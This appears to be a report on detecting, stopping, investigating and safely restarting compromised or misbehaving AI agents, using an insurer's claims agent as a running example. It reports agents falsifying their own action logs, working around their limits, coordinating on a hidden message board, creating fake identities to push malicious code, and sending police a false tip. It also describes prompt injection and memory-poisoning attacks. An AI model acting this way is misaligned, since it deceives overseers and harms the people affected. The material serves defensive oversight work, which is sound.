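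Salesforce's second stop on 28 August went much further, covering Salesloft products other than Drift. Salesloft objected that there was no evidence of malicious activity on its main platform. Mandiant later confirmed that the platform was technically separate from Drift and found only limited reconnaissance there. The wider stop is easier to defend given what Salesforce knew on 28 August, when Mandiant had not yet confirmed the separation. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) records that the connections came back on 7 September, after Mandiant validated Salesloft's repairs.

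Salesforce cut the connection that worried it for ten days, which disrupted work but did not shut down Salesloft's product. Salesloft's customers could not import records from Salesforce or update them there, and the forecasting screens stopped working. But customers could still make calls and send emails, and Salesloft's own AI agents kept running on the data they had last received.

Sources differ on how many customers were affected, and they don't all count the same thing. Salesforce referred to possible unauthorised access to the data of "a small number of customers". Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Record later reported at least 700 victims, citing Austin Larsen, a Google analyst. Salesforce may have meant small relative to its whole customer base, and some of Google's 700 may have lost no data. The shutdowns probably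 affected more organisations than the theft, since they applied to every customer using the connection.

Customers also had to work out whether the attackers could have reached their systems through Drift. Sophos (2025) had not connected Drift directly to Salesforce, which it considered a significant reduction in risk, but it still replaced all the secrets linked to Drift. Elastic, a security software company, investigated even though it had received no notice that it was affected. It found that its Salesforce system was untouched but that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email. The lack of a Salesforce connection was therefore good evidence that a customer's Salesforce records were safe from this attack, but its other systems could still have been exposed.

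### What each signal can prove

The clearest signs of the Drift theft were in login records, but an attacker who hijacks an AI agent through prompt injection may leave no signs there. The signals available to a security operations center (SOC) differ in how much of the attacker's path they show.

| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A credential used from an unfamiliar place or in an unfamiliar way | Whether a thief has it or the owner has changed something |
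| Network | A connection to an unusual destination, or a search for other machines | What the traffic contained and who ordered it |
| Host | A program opening a command line or collecting passwords | Whether this was part of an approved task |
| Decoy credential | An attempt to use a fake key that no real task needs | Who tried it, and whether they also found real keys |
| Agent action log | Which text the agent read and which tools it then used | Why the model chose those actions |
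| Prompt-injection detector | Text that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent | Whether the model followed it |

Identity signals can be very strong when an AI component behaves predictably. Clari/Salesloft published the IP addresses that Drift's traffic should come from and told its partners to investigate any successful Drift login from elsewhere. Unlike an employee who travels, a chat service normally has no reason to log in from an unlisted address, so such a login is good evidence that someone else has the credential. This justifies revoking the credential without waiting to identify who has it.

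On the host machine, the most useful signals are about what a program does. After the Hugging Face breach, Elastic advised companies to watch for programs that process data and then open a command line, and for credentials being collected and later used. It recommended keeping these alerts on even for approved agents, which is sensible because an approved agent can be hijacked. The evidence for Elastic's own detection rules is weaker, because the company sells the software, matched the rules to the attack afterwards using public reports, and demonstrated them on mock data.

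Elastic also lists behaviors that suggest an AI agent is behind an attack, such as repeating a step that already worked or following a skilled move with a malformed command. It recommends using these only as supporting evidence. They may help an analyst tell an agent from a human intruder, but a harmless agent that has lost track of its task could behave the same way.

Use of a decoy credential has few innocent explanations because nobody should be using one. An AI agent, though, may try any key it finds while looking for a way to finish a task, with no attacker involved. Its use of a decoy still shows that it tried to gain access nobody gave it, which meets the definition of a security trigger. The team can then reasonably suspend the agent's access while reading its action log.

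That log is more reliable if the gateway or the tool writes it, because an agent may leave false entries in a record it can influence, as METR found in the OpenAI incident.

Prompt-injection detectors check incoming text. A warning means that suspicious text has arrived, but text that triggers no warning may still be unsafe. Dehghantanha concludes that cleaning inputs and separating instructions from other text help but are not yet reliable. The detector may itself be a language model, and the Coalition for Secure AI calls for strong security controls on such monitors. A warning alone is enough to justify holding back an email, but before disabling the agent, the team would normally also want evidence that it had begun following the email's instructions.

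### Combining weak signals

At 10:02 a detector gives one of the insurer's incoming emails a slightly raised risk score. At 10:03 the agent that read the email opens thirty customer records, although most claims need only one. At 10:04 it sends a long message to an address it has never written to. The email may just be oddly worded, a large family may have thirty policies, and the address may belong to a customer's lawyer. An analyst who saw only one of these signals would probably let the agent continue.

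The three signals are much more serious together. The agent could be working normally only if all three innocent explanations were true in the same session within two minutes. The signals also follow the order of an attack, starting with the attacker's text, then the agent's action, then data leaving the company. This is evidence of an active attack path, which the team could block by disabling outgoing mail. That would stop the data from leaving while the team examined the email.

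Additional alerts add much less evidence of a breach if they share an innocent cause. On the day of a storm, the agent makes more lookups, issues more refunds and runs later into the evening. Three alerts about these changes are hardly stronger evidence than one, because the storm explains them all. An analyst should ask whether one ordinary event could have caused all the alerts.

The records must also share something a SIEM can use to connect them, such as a session ID, an account or an IP address. In Cloudflare's timeline of the Drift theft, someone tried and failed to verify an access token on 9 August. On 12 August, someone logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from the same IP address with a valid Drift credential. Failed checks are common and a valid login looks normal, but the shared address connects the two events.

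The attacker then spent several sessions counting records and studying the system's limits before switching to a new address for the export on 17 August. A search for the old address alone would have missed the export, but the Drift credential would have linked it to the earlier logins. Cloudflare worked this out afterwards from the remaining logs, because the attacker had deleted the export job. It also warns that companies can have difficulty logging traffic between two outside services. With those logs and a rule that compared them promptly, Cloudflare would have had about four and a half days between the first login and the export to revoke the Drift credential.

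## Ways to disable an AI component, from one tool to the whole model

A security team that decides to act on an alert can usually choose how much of an AI system to disable. The options range from blocking a single function, such as refunds, to locking away the files that contain the model. *AI Agent Kill Switch*, a guide from the security vendor Straiker, lists cutting off an agent's tools, suspending its session, isolating it and taking it offline. In *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch*, Olivier (2026) reports that Jonathan Chan, a former security executive, advises reducing an agent's access gradually rather than cutting it all at once. Olivier's company sells access-control software, so he has an interest in this advice, but it fits the way engineers build agents.

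### Eight actions in order of breadth

The order in this table is approximate, and the examples come from the insurer's claims agent.

| Action | Enforcement point | What it stops | What keeps running | Cost to the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one tool | Gateway, or the tool itself | Refunds | Lookups and email | Staff issue refunds by hand |
| Make access read-only | Permissions in the database and payment system | Refunds and changes to records | Lookups, including a thief's | Staff enter every change by hand |
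| Deny outbound traffic | Firewall or gateway | Messages and data leaving the company | Work on internal systems | Customers get no replies |
| Revoke credentials | Identity provider, and the systems that accept the credentials | Access to those systems | The agent's program, and any access through other keys | Everything that shares the credentials stops |
| Suspend the session | Surrounding software | One series of actions | Other sessions, including any that read the same email | One customer waits |
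| Stop the agent | The machine or platform that runs it | All the agent's sessions | Other agents, and copies of its credentials | Staff handle all claims by hand |
| Take the model offline | Model server | Every agent and product that uses the model | Tools, accounts and agents on other models | Several services may fail together |
| Lock the weights | Storage for the weights | Loading new copies of the model | Copies already in a server's memory, and stolen copies | No restarts or updates until staff unlock the files |

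To disable a tool, a team should block it outside the model. If staff only add "do not issue refunds" to the agent's instructions, the surrounding software still has the payment key, and an attacker's text may override the instruction. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, recommends access rules at the tool gateway as the hard limit when guiding the agent is not enough.

Read-only access protects the insurer's money and records but does little against data theft, since a thief only needs to read. Blocking outbound traffic helps more against theft. But if the insurer rents its model from an outside provider, requests to the model are also outbound traffic, so a complete block stops the agent. The team can avoid this by allowing outbound traffic only to the provider's address.

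Revoking a credential cuts off every program that shares it. Many of OpenAI's agents used one login for the package service, so nobody could have revoked it for a single agent. Two practitioners quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* advise giving agents their own identities, with permissions that staff can limit or withdraw. JetStream Security sells a product based on this idea. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, the company claims the product can revoke one agent's permissions without affecting other agents, and restore them later.

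The table lists suspending a session after revoking credentials because suspension stops everything the session is doing, whichever account it uses. Suspension may still disrupt the business less, because only one customer has to wait, whereas revoking the agent's database login interrupts every claim in progress.

Teams often combine several of these actions. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a "hard stop" that ends an agent's network connections, shuts down the containers it runs in, and revokes its access and encryption keys. The article calls this disruptive but sometimes necessary. It treats a manual button, which typically stops everything, as a last resort for faults that the automated responses miss.

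Taking a model offline affects every service that depends on it, and IT Brew warns that some of those services may be critical. Shutting down a model can also take more than one command. A company can turn off individual servers, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that the most powerful systems run across many machines. An insurer that rents a model can only block its own requests, while the provider keeps serving the model to other customers.

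Locking the weights means withdrawing permission to read the files. A server that has already loaded the model no longer needs those files, so a team also has to shut down the running copies. OpenAI reported both steps for its research models on 23 July, and six days later it found a saved copy it had missed. A team's choice among the eight actions also depends on how likely the alert is to be right and how much harm a mistaken stop would do.

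### The delay between an order and its effect

An agent can keep its access for some time after an administrator disables it. Okta, whose software manages logins for other companies, explains in its support pages that the "kill switch" in its product for AI agents is a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's own record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server, which issues the agent's tokens. Once all three are off, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already has stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator explicitly revokes them.

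An agent's tokens can keep working after an administrator disables the agent, because many services accept tokens without contacting the issuer. A token can carry its own expiry time and a digital signature that proves who issued it, and the service checks only these before letting the holder in. This saves a query on every call, but it means the service does not check whether the agent has since been disabled.

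Suppose the insurer's agent makes one call every two seconds and its one-hour token has the full hour left when the administrator disables the three records. In this worst case, the agent can make 1,800 more calls. If each call reads a different customer's record, that is 1,800 customers. If the administrator is equally likely to disable the records at any point in the token's life, half an hour remains on average, which allows 900 calls. A five-minute token allows at most 150 calls.

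The drawback of short-lived tokens is that agents have to renew them constantly, so if the identity provider fails, every agent that depends on it stops within minutes.

The time staff take to respond adds to the delay. Okta states that policy violations and odd behaviour do not trigger its kill switch, and that automatic triggers are planned but not yet available. It advises customers who need a fast response to set up alerts in their SIEM and keep written instructions for the manual steps. If an analyst needs five minutes to read the alert and disable the records, the agent makes another 150 calls in that time.

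Explicitly revoking the token shortens the delay, but only at services that check with the issuer that a token is still valid. A gateway can act sooner by refusing the agent's next call even if the token is still valid, provided that every call passes through the gateway. An attacker who has copied the token can bypass the gateway by connecting to a service directly, as the Drift attacker did with Salesforce. The insurer would therefore do best to block the agent at the gateway first, then revoke its tokens, then disable the three records so that the agent cannot get new tokens.

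### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

Several security companies now sell products that stop AI agents. CrowdStrike announced one, the AI Kill Switch, on 3 November 2026. It is part of Falcon Guardian, the company's platform for monitoring AI agents, and The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* reports that the platform's customers could use it immediately.

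CrowdStrike claims the switch stops a running agent, keeps it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cuts off its access to the company network. An authorised administrator triggers it, and an audit trail records each action. Blocking the restart matters because many systems automatically relaunch a program after it ends, which could undo a stop within seconds.

The announcement promises to end an agent where it runs, but its feature list says the software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the laptop or server itself. DQ Channels, a trade publication, also describes termination on the endpoint as planned. The gateway is also new. In September CrowdStrike described it as a future central control point for a company's AI traffic, including traffic over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.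 SiliconANGLE reported at the time that the gateway was still in pre-beta, an early stage of testing.

Stopping an agent at the gateway has different effects from stopping it on the endpoint. An agent that relies on a model elsewhere cannot plan its next step once the gateway refuses its requests. But a script it has already started, such as one that deletes files on a laptop, does not need the model and can run to the end. An agent whose model and tools are all on the laptop may send nothing through the gateway. Cutting the network would confine the script and the local agent to the machine, but only a stop on the endpoint would end them.

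CrowdStrike's announcement includes no test results and does not give the time between the administrator's order and the stop. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several rival companies that make similar claims, including Trust3 AI, whose product can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. Whether software or a person should give the order is a separate decision from where the stop takes effect.

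Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raised a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He considers it easy to stop an agent but harder to work out in time which one to stop. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders made the first stops five and a half hours after the alert.

### Letting the agent carry out the response

A gateway or an identity provider acts on an agent from outside, without its cooperation. *AIR* (Agent Incident Response), by Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), takes the opposite approach and has the agent check its own work and repair the damage.

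Developers write AIR's rules in ordinary language. Each rule names the tool that activates it, describes an incident, and sets out the repair. For example, the incident might be that a sensitive file now sits in an unprotected folder, and the repair would be to delete the copy and confirm that no others remain. After each step that uses the named tool, the agent checks its surroundings and recent actions to judge whether the incident has occurred. If so, it carries out the repair and abandons its original task. It then writes itself a new rule that blocks similar plans before it acts on them.

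The researchers tested three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave the agents risky tasks and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the repair had worked. They counted only the tasks that led to an incident.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Incidents detected | Average time to check and repair | False alarms on safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 17 seconds | Not reported |
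| Acts in a simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 | 31 seconds | 0 of 50 |
| Uses a web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 38 seconds | 0 of 35 |

These detection rates are good, but the evidence on false alarms is weaker because the browser agent finished only 8 of its 35 safe tasks. There were no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.5%. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

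The researchers treated the harm as irreversible in 18 of the coding agent's 25 categories of risk, including deleting files and posting them online. AIR checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, so in those cases it could only write a rule for next time. When the researchers ran the same 100 coding tasks three times, the rules cut incidents from 54 to 6 and then to none, but this is little evidence of how well they would work on new tasks.

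The agents repaired more incidents when they had written repair steps. The browser agent repaired 98% of incidents with the steps and 77% when it had to work out the repair itself. For the agent in the simulated home, the figures were 92% and 81%. Rules that GPT-5 wrote were less dependable than the developers' own. Some included impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that people should check such rules.

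An agent that repairs its own mistakes can fix damage that a gateway cannot. In one of the paper's examples, an agent pours coffee over a television that is switched on. A gateway could refuse the agent's next action, but the television would stay on and wet. Under AIR, the agent turns off the television and wipes up the coffee.

All of this depends on the agent cooperating and reasoning well. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR may become less reliable on complex tasks, and suggest that the agent hand over to a person when it has low confidence in its judgement. That would help when the agent makes an honest mistake, but much less after a prompt injection, because the model that has accepted the attacker's instructions also decides whether an incident has occurred, and it may be confident that none has. The tests included phishing sites and emails, but the paper reports no test in which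 an attacker tried to make the agent ignore AIR's rules.

OpenAI's agents would have been poor candidates for this kind of self-repair, because some of them wrote false entries into their own records. The insurer needs an external way to stop an agent that may be hijacked or is already working around its limits. An employee or a fresh agent can still carry out AIR's repair steps afterwards.

### Redirecting an agent instead of stopping it

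Check Point, another security company, argues that a kill switch should be the last resort and that it is usually better to steer an agent back to its task, the Finnish technology publication ETN reported in November 2026. If an outside attacker has taken over an agent, Check Point wants it stopped immediately and automatically, because people cannot react as fast as machines. But the company thinks a far more common problem is an agent that pursues its assigned task too doggedly. Such an agent may use a forbidden tool, delete files or fetch data from places it has no permission to access when it meets an obstacle.

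Stopping that second kind of agent also stops its useful work, which may leave a software migration half done or a customer's request unanswered. Check Point adds that if security tools interrupt work too readily, people will look for ways around them.

Its alternative is to compare each action the agent plans with its original task. The system allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer the agent a safe way to continue. If the insurer's agent tried to send a customer's whole file to an unknown address, the system might block the message and suggest a reply to the address on record.

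In Check Point's own experiments, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous action, and the agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no security. ETN gives no figures and notes that the experiments took place in a research setting and did not measure a commercial product. Check Point would also gain if customers preferred steering agents toward safe alternatives.

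Summers, Raghunath and other university researchers (2026) report a similar result with a clearer method in *Environment Steering*. Their system records an agent's actions in database tables and tracks each piece of data as it moves between steps. When a movement breaks a written policy, the system blocks it and tells the agent what it could do instead. No attack succeeded on the AgentDyn benchmark, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without any defence.

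Here the block works outside the agent, so an agent that ignores the suggestion still cannot carry out the blocked action. But it can try other actions, and a policy covers only the actions its writers anticipated. An agent as persistent as OpenAI's might eventually find a gap.

Steering also takes time. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes TRIAD, a system in which a second, smaller model reviews the agent's plan and can send it back for revision before any tool runs. The paper notes that each review adds delay, and it leaves open how well the reviewing model would handle attacks unlike those in its tests.

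Check Point's rule is hard to apply before the team knows whether an attacker is involved. The insurer could steer the agent away from low-risk mistakes by default and limit repeated attempts. For example, the software could suspend the session after three blocked attempts to reach the same records, whether the cause was an attacker or the agent pursuing its task too aggressively.

### Capturing evidence before ending a process

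When a program ends, the computer frees its memory, and any unsaved data is usually lost. For an agent, this may include the text the model was working from, its keys, open connections and pending tool calls. If the agent ran in a temporary container, its files may disappear too. Killing the process before saving this data may stop the attack but destroy the best evidence of how it began.

Losing the saved session matters more with an agent than with most software, because a model may respond differently to the same email the second time. The session may be the only way to find out which text redirected the agent, and so which other copies of that text to look for.

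Cybernews quotes Parnes as saying that the other half of the difficulty with a kill switch is "proving afterward what it did". The vendor JetStream claims to log every action with a timestamp, and CrowdStrike claims to log every use of its kill switch. A log of the switch shows who stopped the agent and when, but not which records the agent had read, so the insurer would still need the agent's own action log.

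Harm may continue while the team collects evidence, but the team can often stop most of it first by cutting the agent's network access and revoking its tokens, which leaves the process in memory. The team can then pause the process, copy its memory and files, and end the process. The copy should include the agent's instructions, its stored memory, the documents it retrieved and the version of the model, since any of these may change before the investigation is over. The copy will probably also contain customer data and working keys, so the team has to store it as carefully as the originals.

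If the agent is deleting files on the machine itself, cutting the network will not stop it, and a team that cannot pause the process should kill it and accept the loss. If the model is rented, some of the evidence is on the provider's servers, and the insurer must request it before the provider's retention period ends.

Automatic repair can also destroy evidence. AIR's sample rule for phishing has the agent close the suspicious email and delete it from the inbox. This protects the next reader but removes the message an investigator would want to see first. Moving the email to a quarantine folder that the agent cannot open would protect the reader just as well and preserve the message.

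## What survives a shutdown, and when to restart

When the insurer ends its claims agent's process, work the agent has already handed to other systems can continue. A refund it requested a minute earlier may still be in the payment system's queue. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, an opinion article from October 2026, warns that stopping an agent may not cancel such an instruction and won't correct customer records the agent has already changed. The insurer has to find these effects and reverse them where it can. It also has to find anything that could restart the incident once the agent is running again.

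### What an agent can leave behind

| What remains | How it can cause more harm | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tokens | Anyone with a copy can log in | Revoking them, or waiting for them to expire |
| Accounts the agent created | They have their own passwords, so revoking the agent's login does not affect them | Finding and deleting every account opened during the incident |
| Scheduled jobs and queued actions | They run later without the agent | Cancelling them in the system that holds them |
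| Other agents | They continue tasks the stopped agent gave them | Cancelling those tasks or stopping the agents |
| Shared files | Other agents and programs read or run them | Quarantining the files |
| Memory | The agent reads a planted note after it restarts | Rebuilding the memory from trusted records |
| Poisoned documents | Any agent that retrieves them may follow them | Removing them from the document store and its search index |
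| Further copies of the model | Someone starts a copy with the same fault | Tracing every saved and running copy |

Ending an agent's run does not delete the accounts it has registered with other services, which usually last until someone deletes them. OpenAI's agents created accounts for themselves on the company's package service, and accounts on outside services are harder to trace. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. One agent created fake identities to win approval for malicious code it had submitted to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. After noticing unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

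Messages can also go unnoticed for a long time. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The insurer should therefore read everything its agent sent during the incident and correct any false statements to customers.

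Some of what survives a shutdown sits in settings that few people would think to check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes malware that spread through about 323 software packages in May 2026. It changed the startup settings of coding agents and text editors so that it ran again before the developer typed anything. This was ordinary malware rather than a hijacked model, and replacing the model or clearing the conversation would not have removed it.

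Memory has the same weakness. In one set of controlled tests that Matsuoka cites, researchers tried to plant false memories through documents and web pages, and one model stored them in up to 99.8% of attempts. When an assistant later retrieved a planted memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases. The overall success rate depended heavily on the model and the software that managed its memory, so these figures do not measure the insurer's risk. They do show that an attack can continue in a new session if the assistant keeps its old memory.

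A team can search for what survived a shutdown much faster if it knows what the agent could reach. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list their service accounts, keys and delegation tokens before an incident. The list should also cover saved models, such as the checkpoint that OpenAI missed until 29 July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many services.

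### Blocking an event and repairing its cause

Suppose an email falsely tells the claims agent that invoices from a certain repair firm need no checking. The agent saves this as a note. At the end of the week, a routine that condenses the agent's notes turns this one into a rule in the claims procedure, and a second agent, which handles car claims, copies the procedure.

If the gateway blocks a refund to the firm, it stops only that refund. If the team then deletes the note, the rule that came from it and the copy of that rule remain. Both agents may still pay the firm until someone removes the rule and its copy.

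*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes stopping an event from repairing its cause. A self-evolving agent updates its own memory, skills, procedures or model from experience, and these updates affect its later behaviour. The claims agent fits this description if it reuses its notes. The survey notes that common measures, such as the share of attacks a defence blocks, don't show whether the cause has been repaired.

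An attacker needs to find only one path that works, while a team that claims to have recovered has to account for every place where the planted information could become active again. Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on how bad information gets in and how to contain it locally, but little on repairing descendants or on how agents behave once they start learning again.

The insurer could test for this by running a copy of the repaired agent through at least one weekly round of note-condensing, then looking for the rule. A test that ended on Thursday would miss it. Tracing descendants is much easier if each note and rule carries a record of where it came from. Without those records, the team may have to restore a copy of the memory from before the email arrived and lose the genuine notes made since.

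The survey also separates permission to store information from permission to act on it. For instance, the agent could be allowed to keep a note that a customer prefers email, but not to treat any note as approval for a payment. A planted note could still mislead the agent, but the payment system would require separate approval.

### A recovery sequence for hidden instructions

Matsuoka's analysis deals with a harder case, in which many agents carry a hidden instruction that does nothing until a later message activates it. The agents then use their ordinary permissions to delete data and perhaps backups. The instruction could be in a model's weights, a shared memory, an add-on or a settings file, and responders may not know which.

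Recovery starts by removing the agents' authority. The team revokes the credentials of agents and automated processes, blocks outbound traffic, and turns off automatic forwarding and synchronisation. It also makes shared storage read-only and isolates the affected machines. These steps work even before anyone finds the hidden instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI advises taking forensic copies before containment, but revoking credentials first does not erase the files.

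Next the team preserves logs stored outside the agents' reach and records a hash of every part of the execution environment, including the model, the software that runs it, startup instructions, add-ons, tool descriptions, memory, document indexes and stored summaries. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Checking only the model's weights would miss the parts an attacker could change most easily.

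A hash can reveal a change to a file only if the team has an earlier hash to compare it with. A mismatch shows that the file changed, but not whether the change was harmful. The claims agent's memory changes every day, so a new hash there means very little, and the team has to examine the notes stored in it.

The team then uses a protected, known-good source to rebuild each part that can change. Matsuoka advises rebuilding memory from records of known origin, because restoring the entire old database could bring back the hidden instruction. Other agents must not synchronise their old state into the rebuilt system. The team restores network and messaging permissions a few at a time, and only after it has replaced credentials, checked the access rules and run tests.

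Backups need protection before any of this begins. Ordinary agents should have no access to the accounts that manage backups and no way to make old copies expire in bulk. At least one copy should be offline or under separate administration. Otherwise, the insurer could follow every later step correctly and still have nothing clean to restore.

Matsuoka's paper is a threat analysis with no new experiments. In the evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case of an attack following the whole path. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, mostly in laboratories, but those demonstrations don't show how well the recovery sequence works or how long it takes. The order of the recovery sequence is still sensible, because removing authority limits the harm even if the team has misjudged the cause. A small insurer facing one malicious email would not need to rebuild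 everything.

### The stand-down drill

A company can check part of this before an incident. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which staff tell agents to stop and then check that the agents have lost access to every system and ceased all activity. Staff should run the drill while the agents work as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss cooperation like that of OpenAI's agents.

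*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky) gives more detailed steps for testing a stop command. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, then withdraws permission halfway through. Staff check whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid and any tasks passed to other processes ended. They use independent evidence because a green light on a dashboard does not prove any of this.

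At the insurer, one test agent could read claims, a second could prepare refunds and a third could write to customers. After giving the shutdown order, staff would look for new entries in the database, payment and mail logs. They would need to keep checking until after any nightly job was due to run, or list the scheduled jobs and confirm that each was gone. The drill should not depend on the agents obeying the order, so the insurer fails if an agent stops when told to but its payment key still works.

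Passing the drill would show only that the stop worked for the agents, tasks and connections tested that day. Staff might still miss an account or job they didn't know about, so the test team could hide a few in advance and see whether the responders find them. A pass also wouldn't cover tools that engineers add later, or show that the security operations centre would recognise a real attack in time to order a shutdown.

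Matthew Rogers of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that small, isolated tests of critical infrastructure do not show whether a whole system will work, as MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports. A drill with three agents is therefore weak evidence that a shutdown would work with three hundred. Matsuoka also recommends that tests cover restarts and restored backups. An agent that has lost access may regain it when a server reloads old settings.

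### When the claims agent can restart

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. Before a restart, an organisation should rebuild from verified copies, check that its monitors and shutdown controls work, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident. The practices classify an action caused by prompt injection as instructed by an adversary. The insurer's most likely incident, prompt injection, therefore falls outside their main definition, but the restart checks still suit it.

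The insurer should first know how the incident happened. If an email redirected the agent, the team should have found that email and any copies, and worked out why the agent could act on it. If nobody can find the cause, the agent could restart with only tasks that avoid the suspected route, such as sorting claims from a fixed form, and with refunds still switched off.

After closing the route the attacker used, the team should replace every credential the agent could read, including those it apparently never used. If the route is still open, the attacker may take the new credentials too. The Mitiga executive's article criticises the agencies' practices for leaving identity records and access tokens out of the layers to be monitored. For the insurer, those records are a good way to confirm that nobody is still using an old key.

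Staff should check the agent's memory separately, including the rules and summaries the agent made from its notes. They should also scan the backlog, because email that arrived during the shutdown may contain another copy of the attack, and the agent would read it within minutes of restarting. They should release the waiting messages in small batches, which would also keep a burst of catch-up work from looking like a new breach.

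The team should then replay the known attack many times against a copy of the agent with simulated payments. If the repaired agent still followed the email in one run out of ten, it would pass a single replay 90% of the time but all 30 of 30 independent replays only about 4% of the time. The team should also vary the email's wording, since a filter may have learned to recognise only the original.

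A good result in the replay is for the gateway or the payment system to deny the action. Matsuoka lists four results that testers should distinguish: the agent recognises the attack, the agent refuses it, an outside control denies the action, or the system recovers without loss. The first two depend on a model that the next attack may fool.

Permissions can then return in stages. The claims agent might spend its first few days reading claims and drafting replies for staff to send. After that, it could send routine replies itself, then issue small refunds up to a daily limit, and finally return to its old limits. Before each stage, the team should decide what would send the agent back a step. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends a phased return, with closer monitoring than usual.

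A named person should approve the restart and record the remaining risk. The agencies recommend that senior leadership be satisfied with the risk before work resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. At the insurer, the approver needs to see all the findings, including those that seemed minor. The leaders who approved OpenAI's 7 July restart did not know about the agents' message board.

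If an incident happens while a company is training its own model, the model may learn from it. The agencies recommend recovering in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

### Restarting too early and staying off too long

An early restart can repeat the incident, and the second one may be worse if the attacker has learned how the team responds. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that containment only halts a threat, and that lifting it before removing the threat recreates the original conditions. The paper concerns catastrophes in which governments might have to shut down networks or power supplies, but the same reasoning applies to a claims agent that is restarted with the planted note still in its memory.

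The harm from keeping the agent off grows with time. Staff handle claims by hand, customers wait longer for money they may need urgently, and tired employees make mistakes. Some may start pasting customer records into other AI tools that the SOC does not monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to return first to minimum viable operations, using temporary workarounds if necessary. The NCSC also recommends rehearsing shutdowns and restarts. From these rehearsals, the insurer would learn how many claims its staff can process without the agent.

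Suppose manual work costs the insurer an extra $9,000 a day and a repeat of the incident would cost $400,000. If another day of checks would cut the chance of a repeat from 10% to 5%, it would save $20,000 on average, which is more than the $9,000 it costs to wait. If a second day would cut the chance only from 5% to 4%, it would save just $4,000 on average, so the insurer would do better to restart after the first.

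If limits on refunds and data access held the possible loss to $50,000, the first extra day of checks would save only $2,500 on average, so the insurer could do a partial restart with those limits and continue checking. A refund limit alone would not be enough, because an agent that can read every customer's record can still leak those records.

The percentages will be rough guesses in a real incident, and the people making them will be under pressure from colleagues who want to restart the agent. The insurer can reduce that pressure by writing down the restart conditions before an incident and keeping enough trained staff to process claims by hand for a week or two.

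## Connecting AI controls to the security operations centre

The insurer's rules for stopping and restarting its claims agent only work if a warning reaches a system that can act on it. In the earlier example of weak signals, three separate systems recorded a suspicious email at 10:02, thirty customer lookups at 10:03 and a message to an unfamiliar address at 10:04, but staff would block the agent at the gateway. The warning has to pass through six links before the SOC can be sure that the agent has stopped.

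| Link | What it does for the insurer | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and identity | Shows that the login belongs to the claims agent, and who is in charge of it | Analysts see a valid login but don't know what uses it or whom to call |
| Action logs in a common format | Give the email, the lookups and the message the same session ID | The three events look unrelated |
| Correlation in the SIEM | Joins the events into one alert | Each signal stays too weak to report |
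| Playbook | Matches the alert to a prepared response | An analyst has to invent the response during the attack |
| Command to the enforcement point | Makes the gateway refuse the agent's next message | Staff have to find and change each system's settings by hand |
| Confirmation | Proves that the gateway is refusing the agent's requests | Staff may believe the agent is off while it carries on |

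Every later link depends on the inventory, since the SOC cannot write a rule for an agent it does not know about. Software can do part of the search. Microsoft's security product Defender detects all custom agents that staff build in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for making agents. A newer service, Agent 365, went on general sale on 1 May 2026. Microsoft (2026) also announced previews of features that look for other agents on laptops and in the cloud, including ones staff set up without approval.

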